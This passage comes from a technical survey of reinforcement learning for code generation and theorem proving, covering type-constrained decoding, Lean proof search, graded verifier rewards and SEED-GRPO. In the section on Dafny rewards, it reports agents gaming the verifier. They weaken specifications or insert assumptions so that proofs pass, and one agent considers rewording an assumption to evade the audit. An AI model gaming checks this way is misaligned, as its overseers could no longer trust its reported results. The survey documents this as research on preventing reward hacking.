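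The checker is a prefix automaton that reads the program character by character and tracks the current construction, the existing variables and their types. From every state the automaton can reach, at least one continuation leads to a complete, well-typed program. If the text so far leaves the automaton in no state, the checker rejects the latest token.

Suppose the variable `num` holds a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`, where `parseInt` requires a string. A parser would accept the continuation `, 10)`, but the type-based checker rejects it because `num` is not a string. The checker accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string first. It finds such conversions by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. In this example, accessing `toString` leads from the number type to a function that returns a string, and calling that function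 leads to the string type.

This search could continue forever, because a program can chain operations without limit. Mündler and colleagues ensured that it stops by leaving out very complex types. The checker is still sound, since every finished program it allows is well typed, but it is not complete, because it blocks some valid programs. It also doesn't support some TypeScript features.

The experiments tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Type errors made up about 94% of all compilation errors, so checking only the grammar would have fixed few of them. When the models wrote functions from a description, type constraints removed an average of 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The median time per problem rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

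Correctness improved much less. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms, and for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. That model had little room for a larger gain because only 17 of the 636 programs it wrote without constraints had failed to compile. When the task was to repair programs that did not compile, the gain was 37%.

### When the constraint blocks correct programs

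The procedure behind these results favored the constrained method. To imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constraint only to resample the failures. The constraint therefore could never block a program that was already valid. The constrained method also got a second attempt at each failed program, which may account for some of the gain.

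Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every attempt from the start. They used the same six models, three temperatures and ten runs per setting, for about 57,000 HumanEval programs. Each attempt had a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. Unconstrained sampling produced more correct programs in all but two settings, where the difference was not statistically significant.

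They then repeated the comparison with TOML, a format for configuration files. Its grammar is simple enough that a checker can accept every syntactically valid file, so they could make the constraint incomplete on purpose, for instance by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. The table gives some of the results at a temperature of 0.1. "Correct" means passing all tests for TypeScript and matching the reference file exactly for TOML.

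| Task and constraint | Model | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript, incomplete type checker | Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| TypeScript, incomplete type checker | Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| TOML, complete grammar | Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| TOML, complete grammar | Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| TOML, complete grammar | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% |
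| TOML, no space before "=" | Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 28.6% |
| TOML, no space before "=" | Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 39.7% |
| TOML, no space before "=" | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 1.9% |

One of the TypeScript problems shows how this harm arises. The task was to count even and odd palindromes, and Gemma-2-2B tended to call a helper function, `isPalindrome`, before defining it. TypeScript allows this, but the checker does not support calls to functions defined later. After the model wrote `is`, the checker blocked the rest of the name, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The finished program was well typed but incorrect, and in other attempts the model repeated itself until it reached the limit.

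Such cases are common. Of 4,231 unconstrained programs from Gemma-2-2B that compiled, the checker would have rejected 982, or 23%.

With the complete TOML grammar, the smallest model improved by 54% in relative terms. The largest model did not improve, because it rarely made syntax mistakes. Removing the space before the equals sign then reduced the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. Nearly all of its attempts after this change hit the limit of 512 tokens or 60 seconds, so the size of the drop depends partly on these limits.

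Forbidding that space excludes no content, since every TOML file has an equivalent without it. The constraint failed because it ruled out what the model almost always writes at that point. Forbidding comments, which the task did not need, made no difference. The harm from an incomplete constraint therefore depends on how much probability the policy gives to the forbidden text. Forcing a policy away from its usual choices doesn't by itself lead to useful alternatives.

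Biagiola and colleagues also trained two of the models with GRPO to adapt them to the type checker. They used problems where the checker had rejected most solutions, and gave a reward of 1 for any program it accepted. On HumanEval, the checker then accepted 92% of programs generated without the constraint, up from 72%. With the constraint, Qwen-2.5-32B's correctness rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its 82.0% without the constraint.

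For Gemma-2-2B, the gap nearly closed, but mainly because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, which favored well-typed programs whether or not they solved the problem.

Another way to avoid an incomplete constraint is to simplify the language. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) designed sLua, a strictly typed variant of the scripting language Lua. Because programs state types before the expressions that use them, the checker has few possible readings to track. It blocks invalid code while keeping every valid program reachable. They suggest that the checker could also supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

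Even a complete and sound constraint changes how often each correct answer appears. Botta and colleagues prove this with strings that must contain at least one zero. If a string has three symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, seven strings qualify. If the sampler checks only finished strings and discards those that fail, each qualifying string has probability 1/7. If a prefix verifier checks each symbol, 110 has probability 1/4 and each of the others 1/8, because the verifier intervenes only after the sampler has drawn 11. Training on constrained attempts must account for this shift, since computing the ratio ρ in GRPO requires knowing the sampling probabilities.

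### Searching over the steps of a proof

Lean can also judge an unfinished proof, one step at a time. After a user states a theorem, Lean displays a proof state, which lists the known facts and the remaining goals. The user then writes a tactic, a command that changes the proof state, and Lean either shows the new state or reports an error. For example, if the known fact is a = b and the goal is b = a, a tactic that reverses the equation finishes the proof. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the complete proof.

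Lean rejects invalid steps immediately, but it falls short of a prefix verifier because the search still has to discover which valid steps lead nowhere. Suppose the goal is to prove that any whole number n is even or odd, and a tactic commits to proving that n is even. Lean accepts the step because proving either half would be enough, but the new goal is false when n is odd.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) combined feedback from the Lean proof checker with a tree search. Its 7-billion-parameter model writes a whole proof, and Lean finds the first error. The software cuts the proof there and adds the valid tactics to a tree in which each node is a proof state. If different tactics lead to the same state, they share a node. The search then selects a node, and the model writes a new ending from there.

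Selecting a node is an exploration problem, because the proof itself earns nothing until it is complete. The search method, RMaxTS, therefore gives a reward of 1 whenever a new ending adds at least one unseen proof state to the tree, and 0 otherwise. At each fork, it takes the branch with the highest value of

W ÷ N + √(2 ln T ÷ N)

where N is the number of times the search has taken the branch, W is the total reward from those visits, and T is the number of visits to all branches at the fork. The first term favors branches that have produced new states, and the second favors branches that the search has neglected. If one branch has produced new states on eight of ten visits and another on neither of two, the scores are 1.50 and 1.58, so the search tries the neglected branch next.

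As the tree grows, unseen states become harder to find, and old rewards make a branch look better than it is. RMaxTS therefore multiplies the weight of each earlier visit by 0.99 for every later visit to the same branch, so a reward from 100 visits ago counts for 37% of its original value.

Xin and colleagues tested the search on miniF2F, a set of 244 high-school and competition problems. With 102,400 samples per problem, sampling whole proofs independently solved 60.2% of the problems (147), tree search without the reward for new states solved 61.1% (149), and tree search with the reward solved 62.7% (153). With a quarter of the samples, the figures were 58.4%, 58.2% and 59.6%. Tree search made little difference without the reward and gave a modest gain with it.

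One likely reason is that a new state may not bring the proof any closer, since a tactic that adds an irrelevant true fact also produces a new state. Xin and colleagues propose, as future work, a model that judges incomplete proofs. They used the new-state reward only in the search and trained the model with ordinary GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted. To avoid groups in which every attempt failed, they chose about 4,500 training theorems that the model could already prove some of the time.

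### Learning from variants of the target problem

That choice of theorems excludes the hardest ones. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems in Lean, generated millions of variants of the target problem and learned from those before solving it. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, whose design follows AlphaZero, the company's earlier program for board games. AlphaProof also learned from millions of problems that software had translated into formal statements.

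When every attempt in a group fails, the policy can train on variants of the target problem. Some variants are easier, so some attempts at them succeed, and what the policy learns from them can raise its chances of solving the target. Lean suits this approach because it can check a proof of any formal statement without a reference answer. If a variant is false, no proof of it will pass, and the attempts only waste computing time.

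AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers saw limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

### How provers work in 2026

The leading provers have since moved from choosing one tactic at a time to writing and revising complete proofs. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on PutnamBench, a set of formalized problems from an undergraduate competition. AlphaProof scored 56%. Seed-Prover 1.5, which revises whole proofs and also splits them into smaller results, scored 87.9% using up to ten GPU-days per problem. Newer models and different amounts of computing also contributed to the difference.

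Requena and colleagues built a simple agent to find out which of an agent's parts matter. Claude Opus 4.5, which has no special training for theorem proving, writes a proof, Lean compiles it, and the errors go back to the model for up to 50 rounds. The model also keeps notes on its earlier failures and can search Lean's mathematical library. The agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench. The average cost across the study's benchmarks was $12.60 per problem.

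In tests on 100 of the problems, feedback from Lean helped most, followed by the notes and then the search tools. Without feedback, 20 independent proof attempts per problem solved only about 5% of the problems. An error message identifies the step that failed, so the next version can keep the rest of the proof instead of starting over, as an independent attempt does.

Lean also allows a proof to contain marked gaps. It checks everything around a gap and displays the goal to be proved there, so a model can write an outline first and then fill in the gaps. Hilbert, another prover that Requena and colleagues discuss, uses this method to split difficult theorems into smaller goals, and splits those again if necessary.

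Suppose a proof needs four independent intermediate results, and the model proves each one in 10% of its attempts. Writing the whole proof at once succeeds, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. Proving the results separately takes an average of ten attempts each, or 40 in total. The saving is similar to that in the example of the 20 zeros, but it depends on an outline whose intermediate results are all true and easy enough for the model to prove.

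Revision can limit exploration because a model can keep repairing a proof whose basic idea is wrong. The system in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) keeps one best proof and revises it using Lean's feedback. When progress stops, it prompts two models for new starting points.

Models have also been trained to use this kind of feedback. Requena and colleagues report that Goedel-Prover-V2, which learned to revise proofs using Lean's messages, outperformed DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with models one-twentieth the size. *Compile to Compress* (2026) notes that the highest scores now come from agent systems that need very large models and a lot of compute.

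General coding agents now do some of the work of formal verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives Anthropic's Claude Code a set of tools for Lean. *CompCert4Lean* (November 2026) presented a port of a verified C compiler to Lean that parallel coding agents helped complete in six weeks.

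## Graded rewards from tests, compilers and solvers

Test suites, compilers and solvers return more detail than pass or fail, and a graded reward uses that detail to rank failed attempts. A pass-or-fail reward leaves it out, including the error messages that help a prover repair a failed proof, and gives all attempts the same score when every attempt in a group fails.

### Ranking a group of failures

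Suppose three attempts at a problem pass 0, 3 and 7 of its ten tests. A graded reward equal to the share of tests passed has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.29, which gives these advantages:

| Tests passed | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | +1.28 |

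With the graded reward, training makes the third program more likely and the first less likely. This helps only if programs like the third are a step toward a correct one.

GRPO also removes the scale of the partial credit because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three attempts at a problem with ten tests pass 0, 0 and 1 of them, the last attempt gets an advantage of +1.41. A fully correct program would get the same advantage alongside two complete failures, so the update pushes the policy equally hard in both cases.

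### From no solutions to nearly all of them

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested graded rewards on problems the base model could not solve. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of colored tape. A factory can remove the tape's first color, add a color to the end and choose the robot's next stop. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language with a new syntax, so the model could not have seen solutions in its pretraining data.

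In the HAS puzzle family, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The family had 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a pass@128 of zero. That means 12,800 failed attempts across 100 problems, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%.

Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts in all. Sun and colleagues compared three reward schedules:

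| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Rose at first, then leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then 1 or 0 | Stayed below 1% full passes for about 450 steps after the switch, then climbed to nearly 100% |

The first stage matters because it gets the policy to the point where full passes occur, though rarely. At a pass rate of 0.5%, for example, about four of the 48 groups in a step would contain a success. The second stage then stops rewarding partly correct programs, so only full passes get a positive advantage, which is +3.87 for a lone success in a group of 16. The 450 steps before the success rate jumped used about 346,000 attempts, and someone watching that rate could easily have stopped the run too early.

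Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, showed the same long plateau and sudden jump on the HAS puzzles. The original model also showed this pattern on a second puzzle family, REGEX, but its performance collapsed when training continued after the jump.

Two attempts to shorten the plateau had mixed results. In the first, the researchers stored successful programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The jump came sooner, but accuracy then rose more slowly, probably because the current policy had not written the stored programs. In the second, they also showed the model its failed tests and let it continue writing. The jump also came sooner, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its original wrong solution.

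Training on easier puzzles first can replace the graded stage if the puzzles are of the right kind. After a set of basic puzzles, one version of the model was trained on REGEX, which like HAS involves matching color patterns, and it then mastered HAS. Another version was trained instead on puzzles that treat the colors as binary digits and compare numbers. These were about as hard as REGEX, but the model's pass rate on HAS stayed low.

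Partial credit did not lead to full solutions in every puzzle family. On the harder PREPEND puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then leveled off, and no program passed all the tests.

DELTA also measured how far new skills transfer, in a separate run that used only the pass-or-fail reward. The model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving polygons. It trained on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, and its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. On problems that combined two of the practiced skills, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. On harder versions of the practiced kinds, its success rate was 50–75% one level of difficulty above the training problems and below 10% three levels above them.

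Performance stayed near zero on special arrangements in which the ball repeats the same path forever. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model fails when a problem needs a different strategy. But an accurate general simulator should handle these cases too, so the failures may also come from simulators that work only in typical situations.

### Why success can arrive suddenly

A long plateau does not mean that the policy has stopped improving. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyze a small transformer that can already perform single steps but must learn to chain L of them in the right order. It earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. Let Δ be the probability it gives to the right next step minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is about Δ^L, and the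 strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

For a problem of 20 steps, raising Δ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the success rate from about one in a million to 12% and makes the signal about 25,000 times stronger. Most of the improvement in single steps therefore happens while the success rate still looks like zero. Once successes become visible, the signal is strong and the remaining improvement happens quickly.

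Long problems provide almost no signal at first, so in this theory the early improvement comes from shorter problems in the same training set. At Δ = 0.5, the expression above is 0.0000005 for 20 steps but 0.016 for five.

How long the plateau lasts depends on R, the ratio between the lengths of successive difficulty levels. Huang and colleagues prove that when R is large, the time before progress begins on the next level grows as d^(C−1), where d is the number of possible states and C is a constant describing how decisively the pretrained part of the model picks a step. When R is moderate, the exponent is smaller by at least C² ÷ (C + R), because the easier level still provides a signal while the next one is becoming learnable.

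They also trained language models to multiply whole numbers, rewarding only exact answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone. On five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training set included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another. When the set included only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers, the model never solved a nine-digit problem.

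This theory explains the shape of DELTA's plateau better than its cause. It assumes that the training problems vary in difficulty and that the reward is for the final answer throughout, whereas the successful HAS run used one puzzle family and changed the reward partway. If easier problems got that run past its plateau, they must have been easier puzzles within the same family.

### Scoring an unfinished proof

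A program verifier can grade failures more precisely than a test suite. Dafny breaks the claim that a program meets its specification into proof obligations, which are separate statements for the SMT solver to prove. For a function that returns the first position of a value in an array, the verifier must show that the returned position holds the value, that no earlier position does, that the function never reads outside the array, and that its loop ends.

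A loop invariant is an annotation that guides the solver. It states something that stays true on every pass through the loop, such as "no position checked so far holds the value". If a proof fails, the verifier reports which obligations it could not prove.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, turn the verifier's report into a reward. The policy acts as an agent with up to 20 turns to run the verifier, execute the program and submit versions, and its best submission determines the reward. In one task, annotation repair, the agent gets a correct program and must write the missing annotations. In the other, code generation, it gets only the specification and must write both the program and the annotations.

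The reward sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions (what must hold when a function returns), preconditions (what must hold when another function calls it), safety, loop invariants and termination. Before the agent starts, the software counts the obligations N that the task requires in each category. If a submission leaves e of them unproved, its score for the category is

r = max(0, N − e) ÷ N

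The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores over the categories that the task uses. Because the counts come from the task, the agent cannot raise its ratio by adding easy things to prove. For example, an invariant that states only "true" always holds but earns nothing. A program that does not compile produces no failed obligations and would otherwise score a perfect 1, so the software sets its ratio to 0.

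For code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. If a task has four postconditions and two preconditions, a submission that proves three postconditions and neither precondition has a ratio of (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 1.5 = 0.5. One that proves both preconditions and no postcondition gets 0.33. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.375 and 0.5, and training would favor the second submission even though it proves none of the results the task asked for. Ma and colleagues saw a similar problem with equal weights on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. A program with trivial invariants and no proof of the postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

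The specification doesn't include the intermediate facts that a proof needs. For annotation repair, where a reference proof exists, the software therefore adds probes that the agent never sees. Each probe inserts an annotation from the reference proof at the same point in the submission and tests whether the agent's own annotations are strong enough to prove it.

A probe inserted as an extra loop invariant would help to prove itself, because the verifier may assume a loop's invariants while checking that they continue to hold. When the researchers inserted probes this way, submissions with empty annotations passed most of them. Such submissions passed only about a third as many when the probes were inserted as separate statements. The software also drops probes that the unannotated program already satisfies. This removes about two-thirds of the probes and leaves most DafnyBench tasks with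 none, so the probes matter mainly on harder proofs.

### Making false proofs unprofitable

An agent can satisfy the verifier without solving the task. It can weaken the specification until almost any program meets it, or add a command that tells the solver to assume the statement it was supposed to prove. Weakened specifications also appear in other systems. Ma and colleagues audit every submission for both problems. One check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, ignoring differences in layout. The other searches for added assumptions, axioms and instructions that exclude code from verification.

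The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1 (if it alters the specification) − 3 (if it assumes what it should prove) + 2 (if the verifier accepts it and it passes both checks)

An agent that never submits gets −1.5. Together these rules produce the following order:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
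| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that relies on a forbidden assumption | −2 or lower |

The gap in reward between the first two rows keeps the policy from settling for partial credit. The penalty for not submitting was needed because most early submissions scored near zero, and without the penalty the policy submitted less and less often over the first 20 steps.

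In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The agent realized this and added an assumption that made the verifier accept every obligation. It would have received a full bonus, but the audit gave it a penalty instead. On its next turn, the agent considered whether an assumption with different wording would escape the check. This could work, because the check finds only the constructs on its list. At the start of training, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. With the largest model, the failure rate on DafnyBench fell almost to zero.

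### What the graded reward added

The main comparison uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on DafnyBench programs held out from training:

| Training signal | Annotation repair (129 programs) | Code generation (124 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised training on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward with audit penalties | 76.7% | 93.5% |

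For code generation, the model trained with the graded reward solved 116 of the 124 problems, and the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward solved 88. This difference is too large to attribute to the choice of test problems. For annotation repair, the difference is only two problems, 99 against 97. Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on these same held-out programs, so all the figures for trained models are probably a little too high.

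Their explanation is that a pass-or-fail reward provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. This is probably part of the reason, but the untrained model started at nearly the same success rate on both tasks, and the choice of reward made a large difference on only one of them. Besides giving partial credit, the graded reward penalizes false proofs, while the pass-or-fail reward gives 0 to false proofs and honest failures alike. The experiment does not separate the effect of this penalty from the effect of partial credit.

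Part of the 93.5% comes from a second model. The researchers trained a copy of the model on annotation repair, froze it and let it rewrite the annotations of each submission during code generation. The agent received the better of the two scores. Without this helper, the graded reward reached 88.7%. The pass-or-fail run also had a helper, trained on the pass-or-fail reward.

The second benchmark, SWE-Proof, uses descriptions of real changes to Python projects, with held-out sets of 109 problems for code generation and 58 for annotation repair. Success rose from 56.3% to 100% on code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% on annotation repair. Apart from 100%, these percentages don't match a whole number of problems out of 109 or 58, but they all match one out of 32, so the test may have covered only part of each set. The rise from 3.1% is the best sign that partial credit can start learning when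 almost nothing passes. But it needed a capable model, as models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained with the same reward never got above 3.4% on annotation repair.

The skills partly carried over to a different language and verifier. After training on Dafny, the model improved from 17.2% to 36.6% in code generation on a set of Rust programs.

### Rewarding each change in compiler errors

A score for the whole attempt does not show which edit helped. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes using compilers and language servers to give a coding agent a reward after every action. Language servers are programs that supply code editors with error messages and definitions.

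The method gives each state of the project a number, called its potential:

Φ = −w_D × D + w_S × S + w_A × A

D is the number of errors and warnings, S measures from 0 to 1 whether the next edit is safe to apply, and A is the confidence that the agent has located the right piece of code. The weights w set how much each part counts. The reward for an action is the new potential times a discount factor γ, minus the old potential. If the tool reports a failure, a penalty is also subtracted.

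In Zhang's example, the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and γ is 1. When an agent tries a rename, the number of errors falls from five to two, S rises from 0 to 1 and A rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924.

Subtracting the old potential prevents the agent from gaining reward by creating errors and then fixing them. If it received 0.5 for each error it fixed and lost nothing for creating one, it could add three errors, fix them and gain 1.5 every time. With the potential, adding the errors lowers the reward by 1.5 and fixing them adds 1.5 back. Zhang builds on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. Zhang notes that this guarantee does not cover the penalty for tool failures. That penalty could lead an agent to avoid useful actions that sometimes fail.

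In a finite episode, the guarantee also requires every ending to have the same potential, normally zero. Otherwise an agent could delete a function that contains five errors, stop there and keep a reward of 2.5. When this condition holds, the shaping rewards in an episode add up to minus the starting potential, which is the same for every attempt at a task. GRPO gives each attempt a single total reward, so the shaping would cancel out, and the attempts in a group where all of them fail would still have the same reward. The method can help only an algorithm that assigns credit to separate steps.

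Zhang gives worked examples and proofs but no training results, so it is unknown how much this reward would help a language model in practice.

### Optimization models and a selective KL penalty

Solvers for optimization problems allow a simpler kind of partial credit. One example in *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is a company that has to deliver at least 200 tires. A plane carries ten tires for $1,000 and a truck carries six for $700. The company wants to make as few trips as possible, with a budget of $22,000 and no more plane trips than truck trips. The policy reasons about the problem, writes a mathematical formulation, and then writes code that passes the formulation to a solver.

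A response earns 0.5 for the required format, another 1 if the code runs and another 2 if the solver's result matches the known optimum. Here the correct answer is 26 trips. A program that allows fractions of a trip gets 25, so it earns 1.5, while a correct one earns 3.5. The check is not sound, because a program that leaves out the budget also gets 26 and earns the full reward.

A second stage of training adds a bonus of 1 when the answer is correct and the formulation uses an advanced technique, such as yes-or-no variables or nonlinear terms. Using the bonus from the start raised accuracy from 29.0% to 31.1% on OptMATH, the hardest of five benchmarks, but lowered it from 96.3% to 92.2% on the simpler NL4OPT. The bonus can evidently reduce accuracy on problems that don't need advanced techniques.

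Chen and colleagues also changed the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. They applied it only to tokens in the formulation and the code, not to the reasoning. They wanted the policy to explore different ways of interpreting a problem without losing its ability to write valid solver code. The table compares this version with the usual penalty and with no penalty. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, followed by the share of programs that ran and returned a valid result.

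| KL penalty | MAMO Complex (211 problems) | IndustryOR (100) | OptMATH (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation and code only | 62.1% / 97.2% | 33.0% / 96.0% | 29.0% / 88.1% |
| Whole response | 58.3% / 97.6% | 30.0% / 95.0% | 26.9% / 89.1% |
| None | 57.8% / 94.8% | 29.0% / 87.0% | 27.5% / 72.5% |

Without the penalty, many more programs failed to run, partly because the policy added irrelevant constraints from the background story. The gains in correct answers are less certain because they are only three to nine problems per benchmark.

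Training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across the five benchmarks from 37.6% to 62.1%. None of the comparisons removes the credit for correct format and for code that runs, so they do not show how much of this gain came from partial credit. The algorithm, REINFORCE++, also compares each attempt with the whole batch instead of its own group, so a group in which every attempt fails can produce nonzero advantages even with a pass-or-fail reward.

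### When partial credit misleads

Partial credit works badly when the easiest way to earn it leads away from a solution. In the HAS puzzles, a program that accepts every robot passes every test where accepting is correct. To do better, the policy has to reject some robots, but its first attempts may reject the wrong ones and score lower. This could be why the per-test reward leveled off so early, although Sun and colleagues did not test the explanation.

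The same thing can happen with a reward for compiling. When researchers trained Gemma-2-2B only to satisfy a type checker, it wrote more well-typed programs but fewer correct ones.

Partial credit can also do harm after the policy has found a correct solution. Suppose three attempts pass 3, 7 and 10 of ten tests:

| Tests passed | Advantage, pass-or-fail | Advantage, share of tests | Advantage, share of tests plus 2 for a full pass |
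|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | −0.71 | −1.28 | −0.87 |
| 7 of 10 | −0.71 | +0.12 | −0.53 |
| 10 of 10 | +1.41 | +1.16 | +1.40 |

When the reward is the share of tests passed, training reinforces a program that fails three tests, even though a correct one is in the same group. Adding a bonus for passing every test, as Ma and colleagues do, makes the faulty program's advantage negative but still ranks it above the one that fails more tests. DELTA's switch to a pass-or-fail reward also stops reinforcing the faulty program, but it no longer ranks the failures, so it works only once the policy produces some programs that pass every test.

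## SEED-GRPO: scaling updates by disagreement among answers

SEED-GRPO, short for "semantic entropy enhanced" GRPO, changes how much each prompt counts in training. When the answers in a group disagree, the method treats the model as uncertain about that prompt and makes a smaller update.

SEED-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive number. This is not an exploration bonus, because an unusual answer gains nothing over a common one. Other methods reward disagreement, which is nearly the opposite idea.

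### From eight answers to one multiplier

Semantic entropy measures how spread out the sampled answers are over distinct meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. Unlike token entropy, it ignores differences in wording.

Minghan Chen and colleagues built it into GRPO in *SEED-GRPO* (2025). For each prompt, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Sample G attempts and compute their advantages from the verifier's rewards, as usual.
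2. Put attempts with the same meaning into one cluster.
3. Estimate the probability of each cluster and compute the semantic entropy, SE.
4. Divide SE by ln G, its value when all G answers differ and count equally.
5. Multiply every advantage in the group by f(α × SE ÷ ln G), where f falls as its input rises and α sets the strength.

Suppose eight attempts at a math problem give the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 40 once. If every attempt counts equally, the clusters have probabilities 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Ordinary entropy weights each cluster by its probability:

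−Σ p ln p = 0.90

The paper's estimator takes a plain average over the K clusters instead:

SE = −(1 ÷ K) Σ ln p = (0.47 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.31

Dividing by ln 8, or 2.08, gives 0.43 for ordinary entropy and 0.63 for the paper's version.

The plain average gives a single stray answer the same weight as the majority answer, so it is never lower than ordinary entropy. It can also rank groups differently. Ordinary entropy is 0.38 for a group split seven to one and 0.69 for a group split four to four. The plain average is 1.11 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, so the nearly unanimous group ranks as more uncertain.

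The released code may not follow this formula. The documentation of maxent_grpo, an independent reimplementation, describes a "Rao-style" entropy, which usually means the probability-weighted version. By default it also weights each attempt by the probability the model gave it, averaged over tokens.

### Why checkable answers are easy to cluster

Math problems suit this method because a program can compare the final answers. SEED-GRPO puts two attempts in the same cluster if their answers are identical, which requires almost no computation and no second model.

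Free-form answers are harder to group by meaning. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to estimate the probability that one sentence implies another. Each new answer is compared with the first member of every existing cluster. It joins the best match if the estimated probability is at least 0.35, and otherwise starts a new cluster. The clusters therefore depend on the order of the answers and on the threshold. This method adds little computing time compared with generating the attempts, so the main advantage of exact comparison is reliability.

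Exact comparison also makes errors, because it separates equivalent answers that are written differently. If the answer is written as 1/2 in three of the five correct attempts and as 0.5 in the other two, their cluster splits in two and the ordinary entropy of the group rises from 0.90 to 1.32.

Semantic entropy also does not account for the reasoning. Different methods that reach the same answer fall into one cluster, so semantic entropy can be zero whether a policy has many methods or has lost all but one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out intermediate steps.

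### How large the cut is

The strength of the method depends on f and α. In an online discussion of *SEED-GRPO*, a reader asked for the exact form of f and was told that any function that shrinks the advantage as entropy rises will do, and that linear, exponential and focal versions all worked well. The simplest linear choice is f(x) = 1 − x.

With that function and the paper's default α of 0.02, the scaling shrinks an advantage by at most 2%. In the group with clusters of five, two and one, the multiplier is 1 − 0.02 × 0.63 = 0.987. If the two attempts that answered 15 are correct, their advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.74.

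The largest cut may be about twice as large in the official code as in the paper. According to d'Aliberti (2025), in *Source code for maxent_grpo.config.grpo*, the official implementation divides α by ln G. The reimplementation's default α is 0.0417, and 0.0417 ÷ ln 8 is 0.02, the paper's figure. If the code then multiplies this by the entropy without dividing by ln G again, the largest cut is 4.2%.

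Both cuts are tiny by the standards of reinforcement learning. Common optimizers such as Adam also adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of any reduction that all prompts share. The remaining effect comes from differences in the reduction between prompts, which are even smaller.

### What happens to rare successes

The table shows the effect on several groups of eight answers, using the paper's estimator, α = 0.02 and f(x) = 1 − x. Each advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward.

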